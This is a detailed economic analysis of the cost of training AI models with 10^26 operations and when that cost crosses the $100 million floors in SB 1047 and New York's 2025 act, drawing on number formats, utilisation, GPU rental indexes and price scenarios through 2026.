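A developer that used the sparse speed by mistake would halve its cost estimate. The H100 run that costs $140 million would appear to cost $70 million, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the law didn't apply. The mistake is easy to miss because the H100's sparse 16-bit speed equals its dense 8-bit speed.

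### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values, and eight bits only 256. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory and the chip can process more of them at once. According to NVIDIA, the 8-bit format FP8 needs half the storage of 16-bit formats and doubles the speed.

The definitions in SB 1047 and New York's 2025 act don't mention precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can perform the same number of operations in as little as half the chip-hours. This cuts the cost of the run by up to half without changing its total for the compute threshold, as an equal fall in rental prices would.

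Two developers could start runs of slightly more than 10^26 operations on the same day, on H100s that rent for $2 an hour. At 40 percent utilisation, a run using 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $140 million, and the law would cover the resulting model. A run using 8-bit arithmetic would cost about $70 million, so that model would be exempt. The 8-bit model may be slightly worse, but the difference is small if the training works properly.

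Several developers have reported training in 8-bit. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes 8-bit training of Behemoth, the largest model in that series, on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Behemoth uses 288 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, that comes to at least 5 × 10^25 operations, about half the legal threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's 8-bit training framework. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek rounds some weights to 4 bits to prepare the model for use, but converts them back to 8 bits for the training arithmetic.

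Training mostly in 4-bit is newer. A B200's rated speed in 4-bit is twice its rated speed in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations in 4-bit would take 7.7 million chip-hours, and the break-even price would be $12.96 per chip-hour.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the first long test of 4-bit training, which used a model with 12 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. The model's accuracy was comparable to that of 8-bit training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extended the method to a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, and 20 trillion tokens. To measure the loss of quality, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training and continued training the copies in 16-bit. The 4-bit model's prediction error was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the copies. When training later became unstable,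 switching to 16-bit didn't fix it, so the 4-bit format probably wasn't the cause.

Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't show that the $12.96 figure is realistic. NVIDIA kept several parts of the network in higher precision, including the last 16 layers, and those parts don't get the full speedup. The main training run also used only about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the legal threshold, although NVIDIA knew of no larger stable run in its 4-bit format.

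Outsiders can't tell which format the developer used for many of the leading models. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. It projected that 8-bit training would become standard by around 2028 if it spread as quickly as earlier formats had. But it also found that new formats tend to appear first in models near the frontier, the ones a threshold of 10^26 is meant to cover. Someone who knows the rental price and the number of operations could therefore still be wrong about a model's cost by a factor of nearly two.

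### Utilisation in practice

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time on tasks other than arithmetic. In an account of training a large advertising model, Meta (2026) lists the main causes of lost speed as communication between chips, uneven workloads, waiting for the slowest chips, and repeating calculations to save memory.

Shorter number formats speed up multiplication, but they don't speed up all of this other work equally. Suppose a 16-bit run on H100s has 40 percent utilisation and spends 60 percent of its time on multiplications that would take half as long in 8-bit. Switching to 8-bit cuts the total time by 30 percent and raises the break-even price from $1.42 to $2.04, well below the $2.85 in the table. Utilisation falls to 29 percent when measured against the higher 8-bit peak.

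Published speeds for 8-bit training are lower still. The DeepSeek-V3 figures in the next table come from NVIDIA's tests reported in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

| Model and chip | Sustained speed per chip, trillion operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth, probably H100 | 390 | 71 million | $1.40 |
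| DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 368 | 75 million | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 1,048 | 27 million | $3.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,233 | 23 million | $4.44 |

The first three speeds are between 19 and 21 percent of the chips' 8-bit peaks. The GB200 system uses a slightly faster version of the B200. At those speeds, an H100 has about the same break-even price in 8-bit as in 16-bit at 40 percent utilisation. The $2.85 and $6.48 in the first table are therefore too high for models like these.

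8-bit arithmetic may still have made both models faster than they would have been in 16-bit. Both are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. That design reduces the number of operations, but chips have to exchange more data and some get more work than others, which could have slowed training. Llama 3 405B, an earlier Meta model that uses all its weights for every token, had about twice Behemoth's utilisation.

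The DeepSeek-V3 results may also be better than a real run would achieve. NVIDIA forced the work to spread evenly across the model's experts, and its H100 test used 1,024 chips, far fewer than a run of 10^26 operations would need. Speeds measured during normal running leave out the hours when a fault has stopped training, which the developer still pays for.

Lower utilisation raises the cost of a run but not its number of operations, so a dollar floor can cover an inefficient developer and exempt an efficient one. Suppose H100s rent for $3 an hour and two developers each train in 8-bit with just over 10^26 operations. The developer with 35 percent utilisation pays $120 million, and the one with 45 percent pays $94 million. Neither bill specified a utilisation rate, and a developer would have had to predict its own before training started. A prediction of 45 percent might have been reasonable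 even if the run later reached only 35 percent.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, takes 60 to 80 percent of training time, according to *BatchGen*, a 2026 paper on running models efficiently.

Rollouts use chips inefficiently because a model writes one token at a time. *TIDE* (2026) explains that the chip has to load the model's full weights from memory for each token, so memory speed limits it more than arithmetic speed does. Attempts also vary in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest attempts. In *TIDE*'s tests, idle and inefficient time used up 17 to 40 percent of the chip-hours in each training step. Chips also sit idle while a model waits for slow outside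 tools, which in *JigsawRL* (2026) could take up more than half of the total time.

In its own cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. The 40 percent used in the first table is above both ranges.

A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can therefore account for a large part of the cost. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training at 40 percent utilisation and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at 10 percent, all on H100s in 16-bit. Each stage takes about 56 million chip-hours, so reinforcement learning accounts for half of the cost with a fifth of the operations. Utilisation for the whole run is 25 percent, which lowers the break-even price from $1.42 to $0.89 per chip-hour.

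In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training towards a compute threshold, partly because later training usually used only about 1 percent as much compute. The largest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. At 14 percent, later training would add more than half to the chip-hours if it ran at 10 percent utilisation and pre-training ran at 40 percent. Whether a law counts later training can therefore matter more for the cost floor than for the compute threshold. New York's 2025 act was unclear on whether it counts.

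Lower precision can recover some of the lost speed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek uses 4-bit weights for rollouts, which reduces the data each chip has to load.

### Published estimates

Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million and 10^25 cost $7 million. They assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called "rather optimistic", and counted only the computing for the final pre-training run, not staff or experiments.

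Their note on the estimate gives no utilisation rate or number format, but the arithmetic suggests they assumed 8-bit training. At $1.80 an hour, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours. To perform 10^26 operations in that time, each chip would have to sustain about 714 trillion operations a second, which is 72 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak or 36 percent of its 8-bit peak. Sustaining 72 percent would be exceptionally high for a large run. At the same rental price, a 16-bit run with 40 percent utilisation would cost $126 million. Foley & Lardner's estimate from the same year, about $100 million, is between the two.

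Epoch AI's assumptions give a higher range. Besides the utilisation rates above, it assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and the 16-bit speed of the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, unless a developer reports using 8-bit. A run of 10^26 operations consisting entirely of pre-training would cost $120 million with the most favourable values and $562 million with the least favourable. The midpoints of the price and utilisation ranges give about $253 million.

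The highest of these estimates is eight times the lowest, although all of them are for the same number of operations on nearly identical chips. Differences in assumed speed explain more of the gap than differences in rental price.

### Owned and rented chips

Large developers often own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, so the public rental price may be far from what they pay. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training runs by both a rental method and an ownership method. The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a historical cloud price. The ownership method adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity.

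The ownership method starts with the price of a chip and adds its share of the server and network, which together roughly double the price. Cottier and colleagues then assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better chips appear. A hypothetical $20,000 chip would cost about $40,000 with the server and network, and when new it would lose about $1.47 in value every hour. At that rate, a run of 70 million chip-hours would cost $103 million before electricity.

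A second developer does the same run on the same day with identical chips that it bought a year earlier at the same price. Its chips are now worth 72 percent of what it paid, so they lose only $1.07 in value an hour and its run costs $75 million. A law that used ownership costs could cover the first developer's model and exempt the second's.

Real estimates also depend heavily on the method. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, counting electricity and the hardware's loss in value. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but OpenAI could keep using it after the run. When Cottier and colleagues included experiments and other development work, the loss in hardware value alone came to $90 million.

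For the pre-2024 models in the study, the rental method gave costs about twice as high as the ownership method. Some of that difference is presumably the cloud company's profit. But rental prices also have to cover buildings, maintenance, staff and loan interest, which the ownership estimates leave out, so owning chips probably saves less than the difference suggests.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for frontier models where the data allow it, because it is closer to what developers pay. SB 1047 used rental prices instead, and New York's 2025 act followed it. Rental prices have practical advantages for a legal test, because an ownership cost depends on when a developer bought its chips and how quickly it writes down their value. A developer could lower its reported cost by assuming that its chips last longer, and a regulator would need access to its accounts to check.

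The rental basis also makes the floor easier to pass. If renting costs twice as much as owning, a run that costs its developer $60 million counts as $120 million, and the law covers it. The crossing date would come earlier on the ownership basis, by nearly two years if computing per dollar improved by 45 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for chips. The gap between the two bases can widen when chips are scarce, because rents can rise while what a developer paid for its chips stays the same.

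## How chip prices and rental prices have moved

The prices of buying and renting AI chips can move separately, and they did in 2026. A dollar spent on new chips bought far more computing in 2025 than in 2023. Hourly rents for any given chip also fell over that period, but then rose sharply. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 act both priced training at cloud rental rates, so rents matter more for their cost floors than chip prices do.

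### What a dollar of new chips buys

The growth rate of 49 percent a year in earlier sections comes from a study of 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what the buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips count for more. If buyers spent $9 billion on H100s and $1 billion on a chip with twice the performance per dollar, the average performance per dollar that quarter would be 10 percent above the H100's.

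The study measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each number. An H100 gets the same score in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles its speed. The trend therefore leaves out what a developer saves by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

Most of the growth in performance per dollar came when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70 percent of spending still went to the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Epoch AI's price for them fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and average performance per dollar across all chips improved by 6 percent a year until mid-2024. In NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, the GB200 offered about 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 offered about 2.33 times. By the end of 2025, those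 two chips accounted for 79 percent of spending, and average performance per dollar had been roughly doubling each year.

The 49 percent figure depends a good deal on how the growth rate is calculated, because the data cover so few generations. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49 percent a year. Performance per dollar in the last quarter was 2.5 times that in the first, or growth of about 40 percent a year. Both figures are within the 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

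The study also has limits that matter for pricing a training run:

- It uses peak speeds. On paper, a GB300 gives 32 percent more performance per dollar than a GB200. In NVIDIA's own training tests with DeepSeek-V3, it was only 18 percent faster, which would be an 18 percent gain per dollar if the two chips cost the same.
- Apart from the H100 and H200, each chip keeps one price throughout, so the study misses later discounts and price rises. The prices also cover only the chip, without the server around it.
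- It counts chips when companies sell them, which may be well before anyone trains a model on them.
- For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times the H100 on that basis, but in this period outsiders could only rent one, at whatever margin Google added.

Epoch AI's older estimates were slower. In 2022 the group looked at 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year. A follow-up in 2023 gave 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning, about 39 percent a year. Those studies followed chips as they were released, while the new one weights them by what buyers spent, so the higher rate isn't proof that progress has sped up. (A comparison across generations in the new study gives much the same rate as its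 trend: the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or 49 percent a year over nine years.)

### Rents from 2023 to early 2026

Renters can rent a chip on demand by the hour or sign a contract for months or years. They can also rent spot capacity, which is usually cheaper because the cloud company can take it back at short notice. The sellers are hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips).

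The longest public series of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and then climbed to $2.35 by March 2026, according to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Its price page, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, has the longer history. The contract ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the composite average combines quotes from many cloud companies with the survey data.

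| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | No figure | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
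| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |

From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the range of H100 contract rents fell by 43 percent. The purchase price barely changed, so rents fell relative to purchase prices, the reverse of what happened in 2026. After October 2025, rents rose for five months, and by March 2026 one-year contracts were back at the midpoint of their range for the second quarter of 2024. Extending the 2023–2025 trend to March 2026 would have given an estimate that was much too low.

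The composite index hardly moved during the same five months. It gives more weight to hyperscalers, which tend to change their posted prices only occasionally. SemiAnalysis explains that in the on-demand market, the share of chips in use changes first, and posted prices often change only after contract prices do. By February, on-demand H100s were sold out, so their posted prices were a poor guide to the market.

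SB 1047 would have been awkward to apply in March 2026. A developer starting a run that month could have used the composite and concluded that computing cost the same as in October, or used one-year contracts and concluded that it cost 38 percent more. The bill specified "average market prices," and either series could have fit that description.

### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes most of the rise to demand, especially for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. A person typing questions into a chatbot uses a little computing at a time, whereas agents working in parallel can run continuously. SemiAnalysis points to the coding agent Claude Code and to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators added to the demand, as did models that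 anyone can download and run on rented chips.

Tunguz, a venture investor, noticed that jumps in B200 rental prices since September 2025 came with or just after major model releases. This is weak evidence that demand drove the jumps, because labs release major models so often that a jump in almost any month would fall close to one.

On the supply side, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory would reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers were unsure what their parts would cost, so they raised AI server prices by more than the cost of parts had risen. This reduced the expected profit from new clusters, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned them, which kept chips off the rental market as demand grew. These price increases are also a reason to be careful with a chip-price trend that ends in 2025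 and leaves out the cost of the server.

Existing chips didn't come back onto the market either, because AI labs renewed their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters, in some cases at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis thought the shortage could reinforce itself for a while, since cloud companies that expect prices to rise buy hardware early, which makes it scarcer.

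SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so its comparison of the market to "trying to buy drugs" should probably be treated with a little caution. But others in the market also reported rising prices. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who founded the price-data company Silicon Data, recalled that people used to ask why anyone needed an index if prices would "keep going down forever". Prices did fall across all chips in 2025. Since January 2026, she said, on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 percent for the A100, H100 and B200. The A100 dates from 2020, so the increase extended to older hardware.

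### The rest of 2026

The B200's rental price was more volatile over the year than the H100's. Ornn, which is building a marketplace for computing, publishes an index that listed the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March. Six weeks later, Tunguz put the price at $4.95. It reached $6.11 on May 30 and then fell, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on CNBC's coverage. In late June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the price would return to its peak.

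It probably did. One market aggregator gives B200 prices from Ornn, Platts, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis in late 2026 that run from $6.62 to $8.92, so even the lowest is above the May record. The same aggregator has Silicon Data's H100 price at $3.08 in November, up 57 percent in a year, and its B200 price at $7.21, up from $4.59. These are second-hand figures, but Silicon Data's own comparison over a shorter period points the same way. Its B200 spot price rose 28 percent between May and November, as 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, and the increase was clearly larger than for the H100 and A100. (If the two chips rose by the same percentage over the full year, the H100 must have risen faster before May.)

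Prices for longer contracts rose less. Over the same six months, Silicon Data's B200 price rose 22 percent for a 12-month contract and 14 percent for a 24-month contract. The smaller increases suggest that renters expected the shortage to ease.

Changes in posted rental prices also varied with the age of the chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks on-demand prices for 17 GPU models at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The increase for the newest group is a misleading measure of rent inflation because much of it presumably came from expensive new chips joining the group. The group includes the B200, B300 and a recent gaming card, and few or none of these were available to rent in October 2024. The 19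 percent rise for the middle group, which includes the H100, is closer to a like-for-like comparison, though its mix of listings also changes.

### Why the indexes disagree

The highest of the four late-2026 prices for a B200 is 35 percent above the lowest, and the gap was wider in the spring. In early March, when Ornn's B200 index was $2.31, SemiAnalysis heard of customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. SemiAnalysis's own composite index for the chip was $3.68 in April. Each index depends on whose prices and which kinds of rental it includes, and every publisher has chosen differently.

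| Index | What the publisher uses |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | A monthly survey, checked against actual transactions |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly quotes from many sellers, with extra weight on hyperscalers, plus survey data for the H100 |
| Silicon Data H100 | Prices from many rental platforms, adjusted for differences between machines |
| Ornn Compute Price Index | Completed trades |
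| Platts US GPU Compute | Daily assessments for on-demand and interruptible rental in the United States |
| CF Benchmarks H100 | Neoclouds only |

Silicon Data (2025) says its H100 index, launched in May 2025, drew on 3.5 million price observations from around the world. H100 machines differ in their setup, so the company has to convert their prices to a common standard, and how it does this is a judgement that can change the result.

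a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* describes Ornn's price index as built from "cleared trades rather than scraped list prices". a16z crypto led Ornn's $33 million seed round, but the principle is sound, since a completed trade shows a price that somebody actually paid. The weakness is probably which trades the index includes. SemiAnalysis notes that most large rentals are private deals between two companies, and an index can't include trades its publisher never sees.

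S&P Global's Platts division, best known for pricing oil and gas, began publishing prices for AI computing power on December 1, 2026. According to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, it publishes 16 prices a day for four NVIDIA chips: the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Each chip has an on-demand price and an interruptible price, both given in dollars per chip-hour and in dollars per million tokens of output. Only the chip-hour prices would help with SB 1047's calculation. New York's act specified published American prices, and a daily American assessment from an established publisher comes closer to that than anything available when the legislature passed the act. A developer near the floor would still have had to choose between the on-demand and interruptible prices.

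Publishers also need rules for missing and strange data. The rules in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) provide for carrying old quotes forward and screening out extreme ones. SemiAnalysis does both for its composite, and also rejects a price that jumps implausibly from one hour to the next. These rules protect an index from typing errors, but they could also make it slow to show a real jump, like the one in rents in 2026.

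Contract length matters even more than the choice of index. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared data centre operators' annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while recent three-year contracts at another operator, IREN, brought in more than $20 million. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft brought in $9.7 million, less than a quarter of the revenue from CoreWeave's short contracts.

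SemiAnalysis gives about 24,000 GB300 chips for 50 megawatts. At that density, if the chips are rented every hour of the year, $40 million per megawatt per year is about $9.50 per chip-hour, and $9.7 million is about $2.30. Some of the gap reflects timing, because companies can't reprice a five-year contract when the market rises. But a developer on the new contract could be paying about four times as much as one on the old contract to train on the same kind of chip in the same month.

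A long contract isn't always cheaper than renting on demand, though. In April 2026, Silicon Data launched a forward curve, a set of prices for renting a chip at future dates. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it showed that long-term deals could cost more, because some companies were so worried about getting chips later that they paid extra to reserve them.

A forward curve can be badly wrong about when prices will cross a legal floor. The market aggregator cites one that had implied a price of $3.91 an hour for a B200, but the indexes later recorded $6.62 to $8.92. Forward prices combine what traders expect with what they will pay to avoid risk, and hardly anyone in this market expected prices that high.

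### Why better chips did not make renting cheaper

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to collapse as Blackwell chips became common, according to SemiAnalysis. They reasoned that a Blackwell chip performs an operation for less money, so H100 owners would have to cut their rents to keep customers.

That holds if cloud companies have chips to spare. In a shortage, the rent depends on what the last customer served will pay for computing, and very little on the owner's costs. A cloud company with new, efficient chips can rent out every chip at the going rate, so it has no reason to charge less and keeps the saving as profit. Renters start to benefit only when total supply grows faster than demand.

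Silicon Data reported that in November 2026 a B200 rented for $7.21 and an H100 for $3.08. The B200 rented for 2.34 times as much, and its peak arithmetic speed is about 2.3 times as high, so at equal utilisation a renter got no more computing per dollar from the newer chip. For buyers, Epoch AI's figures give the closely related GB200 about 76 percent more performance per dollar than the H100. At these prices, the companies that owned the chips kept all of that improvement.

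The result depends on the index and the month. On Ornn's figures, the B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than the H200 in early March, which puts the H200 at about $2.03. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a renter who could find a B200 at that price got about twice as much computing per dollar as from an H200. Six weeks later the gap had grown to $1.80, and the B200 gave only about 45 percent more computing per dollar.

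Customers also rent chips for reasons other than arithmetic speed. The largest Blackwell systems link 72 chips closely, which helps when a company serves a very large model to many users. SemiAnalysis says that H100s can still give the best value for some training work. If companies that serve models bid up the price of Blackwell chips, an older chip may be the cheapest choice for a 10^26-operation training run.

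The price of AI services can fall while the price of computing rises. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) compares Silicon Data's chip rental prices with the prices that customers pay per token. Over 2026, rental prices rose while token prices fell sharply, because cheap open models had appeared and OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. A cheaper token can come from a smaller model, more efficient software or a seller that accepts a loss, none of which lowers the cost of 10^26 training operations.

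### Falling rents at the end of 2026

In late November, reports of the opposite problem, excess supply, began to appear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* said the excess had arisen suddenly in the preceding weeks. In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some AI startups had rented more servers than they could use and were quietly looking for someone to take them over.

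Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip-hour, after Anthropic returned some chips. Parekh also expected American curbs on Chinese companies' access to NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia to free up capacity for American labs, at least for a while.

Two companies that track prices published figures on December 4 that seem to conflict. SemiAnalysis said that rental contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 percent in November, and that many contracts had become cheaper month over month for the first time, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Silicon Data's figures showed B200 prices up 28 percent since May.

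The Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis figures can both be right. Silicon Data compared November with May, so its figure would be positive even if rents had peaked in October and then dropped. SemiAnalysis compared November with October, and it looked at newer chips and at contracts instead of spot rentals. One-year B200 contracts had gone up 22 percent since May, and a 10 percent fall would undo a little over half of a rise that size. One month of lower prices doesn't establish a new trend, and the B200 had already had one false peak that year.

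Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the average combined two separate markets. According to 金融界, he said rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections between chips, and falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered less. He added that SpaceX was urgently looking for GB300s already in operation so it could keep the rest of its Colossus 2 computer for training.

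Musk is not a neutral observer, since SpaceX earns money from large clusters, and its reported rent cut is hard to reconcile with steeply rising prices. But the distinction between small rentals and large clusters matters for these laws, because anyone who trains with 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips working closely together for months. At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months. If Musk is right, an index that includes many small rentals could fall while the clusters frontier developers need become more expensive. Neither SB 1047 nor New York's 2025 act specified whether its average price was for any customer or for one renting a cluster big enough to train a covered model.

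## When a run of 10^26 operations falls below $100 million

Silicon Data put the rent of a B200 at $4.59 an hour in November 2025 and $7.21 in November 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, those prices and the company's H100 prices give the following costs for a run of 10^26 operations:

| Chip and number format | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 8-bit | $71 million | $111 million |
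| B200, 16-bit | $142 million | $222 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $69 million | $108 million |
| H100, 16-bit | $138 million | $216 million |

On these figures, an 8-bit run cost less than $100 million in late 2025, but a year later rising rents had pushed the cost above $100 million. A 16-bit run cost more than $100 million in both months. The choice of chip made almost no difference.

In November 2025, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 8-bit operations on a B200, so a cost floor of that amount would have exempted runs between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A year later, $100 million bought only 9 × 10^25, so the floor would no longer have exempted any run above 10^26.

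The 8-bit run probably passed $100 million again in the late summer of 2026. 钛媒体 reports that Silicon Data's B200 rental price rose 28 percent between May and November, which implies a price of about $5.63 an hour in May and a cost of $87 million for the run. The run costs $100 million at $6.48 an hour. The price would have reached that level in late August if it rose steadily, but rental prices don't usually rise steadily. Ornn's B200 index more than doubled in six weeks that spring, which would have raised the cost of a 16-bit run from $71 million to $153 million, so on that index even the 16-bit run was briefly below $100 million.

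### How the choice of price can decide the answer

In late 2026, four indexes put the price of a B200 at between $6.62 and $8.92 an hour, and a two-year contract cost $5.99 an hour. The last column of this table shows the utilisation at which an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. At higher utilisation, the run costs less and falls below the threshold.

| B200 price | Cost in 8-bit | Cost in 16-bit | Utilisation at which 8-bit costs $100 million |
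|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year contract, $5.99 | $92 million | $185 million | 37 percent |
| Lowest index, $6.62 | $102 million | $204 million | 41 percent |
| Silicon Data, $7.21 | $111 million | $222 million | 45 percent |
| Highest index, $8.92 | $138 million | $275 million | 55 percent |

At 40 percent utilisation, the 8-bit run costs more than $100 million on all four indexes, but not at the two-year contract price. At 43 percent, the result depends on the index, with the run costing $95 million on the lowest and $104 million at Silicon Data's price.

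Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that a fair average price includes long contracts as well as short rentals. If the developer gave two-year contracts 60 percent of the weight and Silicon Data's price 40 percent, the 8-bit run would cost just under $100 million. With equal weights, it would cost $102 million.

Whether the run's cost fell below $100 million in 2025 also depends on utilisation. At $4.59 an hour, an 8-bit run cost less than $100 million only if utilisation was above 28 percent. The speed NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on a GB200 is 23 percent of a B200's 8-bit peak. At that speed, the run would have cost about $122 million in November 2025 and $191 million a year later, so it would have stayed above $100 million throughout.

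In November 2026, a 16-bit training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million at Silicon Data's price only if the developer achieved more than 89 percent utilisation. No large training run comes close to that.

### The crossing-date formula

Let K be the cost of a 10^26 run today, F the floor, and g the yearly growth in the computing that a dollar buys. After t years the run costs K / (1 + g)^t. Setting this equal to F and solving for t gives:

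years to crossing = ln(K / F) / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 16-bit run at Silicon Data's November 2026 price, K / F is 2.22. If the floor is not indexed to inflation, g is the nominal growth rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 45 percent a year for chip purchases. The run's cost would then fall below the floor after ln(2.22) / ln(1.45) = 0.80 / 0.37, or a little over two years.

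With an indexed floor, g is the real growth rate, 49 percent. If both floors start at $100 million, the run's cost falls below the indexed floor after 2.0 years, less than two months sooner than the 2.15 years it takes with the fixed floor.

The formula adjusts the floor for inflation continuously, but SB 1047's floor would have changed only on January 1. At the start of 2027, for example, it would have risen from about $103.1 million to roughly $106.5 million. If the price per operation fell at Epoch AI's nominal rate from mid-November, an 8-bit run would cost about $106.1 million that day. The law would therefore have covered the run if it started on December 31, but not if it started a day later.

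A negative answer usually means the cost is already below the floor. If the cost is above the floor and prices are rising, a negative answer instead gives the time since the cost rose past the floor. With flat prices, ln(1 + g) is zero and there is no crossing date.

When today's cost is close to the floor, small errors in estimating it matter a good deal. At 45 percent growth, a 10 percent error moves the date by about three months, and an error of a factor of two moves it by almost two years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can have the same effect as almost two years of falling prices.

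In November 2025, when a 16-bit run cost $142 million, the formula would have predicted that the cost would fall below $100 million in October 2026. Instead, the cost rose by 57 percent, and the formula now gives a date in early 2029.

### Four scenarios from late 2026

The next table shows what would happen to a fixed $100 million floor if the price per operation followed one of four paths. These are original calculations, not published forecasts, and they make several assumptions:

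- The starting point is Silicon Data's B200 price for November 2026, and utilisation stays at 40 percent.
- The price changes smoothly at a constant yearly rate.
- Renters can switch to newer chips when those become cheaper per operation, so the B200's own rent doesn't have to follow the same path.
- The floor has no inflation adjustment.

| Scenario | 16-bit run crosses | 8-bit run crosses | Cost in November 2028, 16-bit | Cost in November 2028, 8-bit |
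|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar grows 45 percent a year (Epoch AI's rate) | After 2.2 years, in early 2029 | After about 3 months, in early 2027 | $106 million | $53 million |
| Computing per dollar grows 22.5 percent a year (half that rate) | After 3.9 years, in late 2030 | After about 6 months, in spring 2027 | $148 million | $74 million |
| Prices stay flat | Never | Never | $222 million | $111 million |
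| Prices rise 20 percent a year | Never | Never | $320 million | $160 million |

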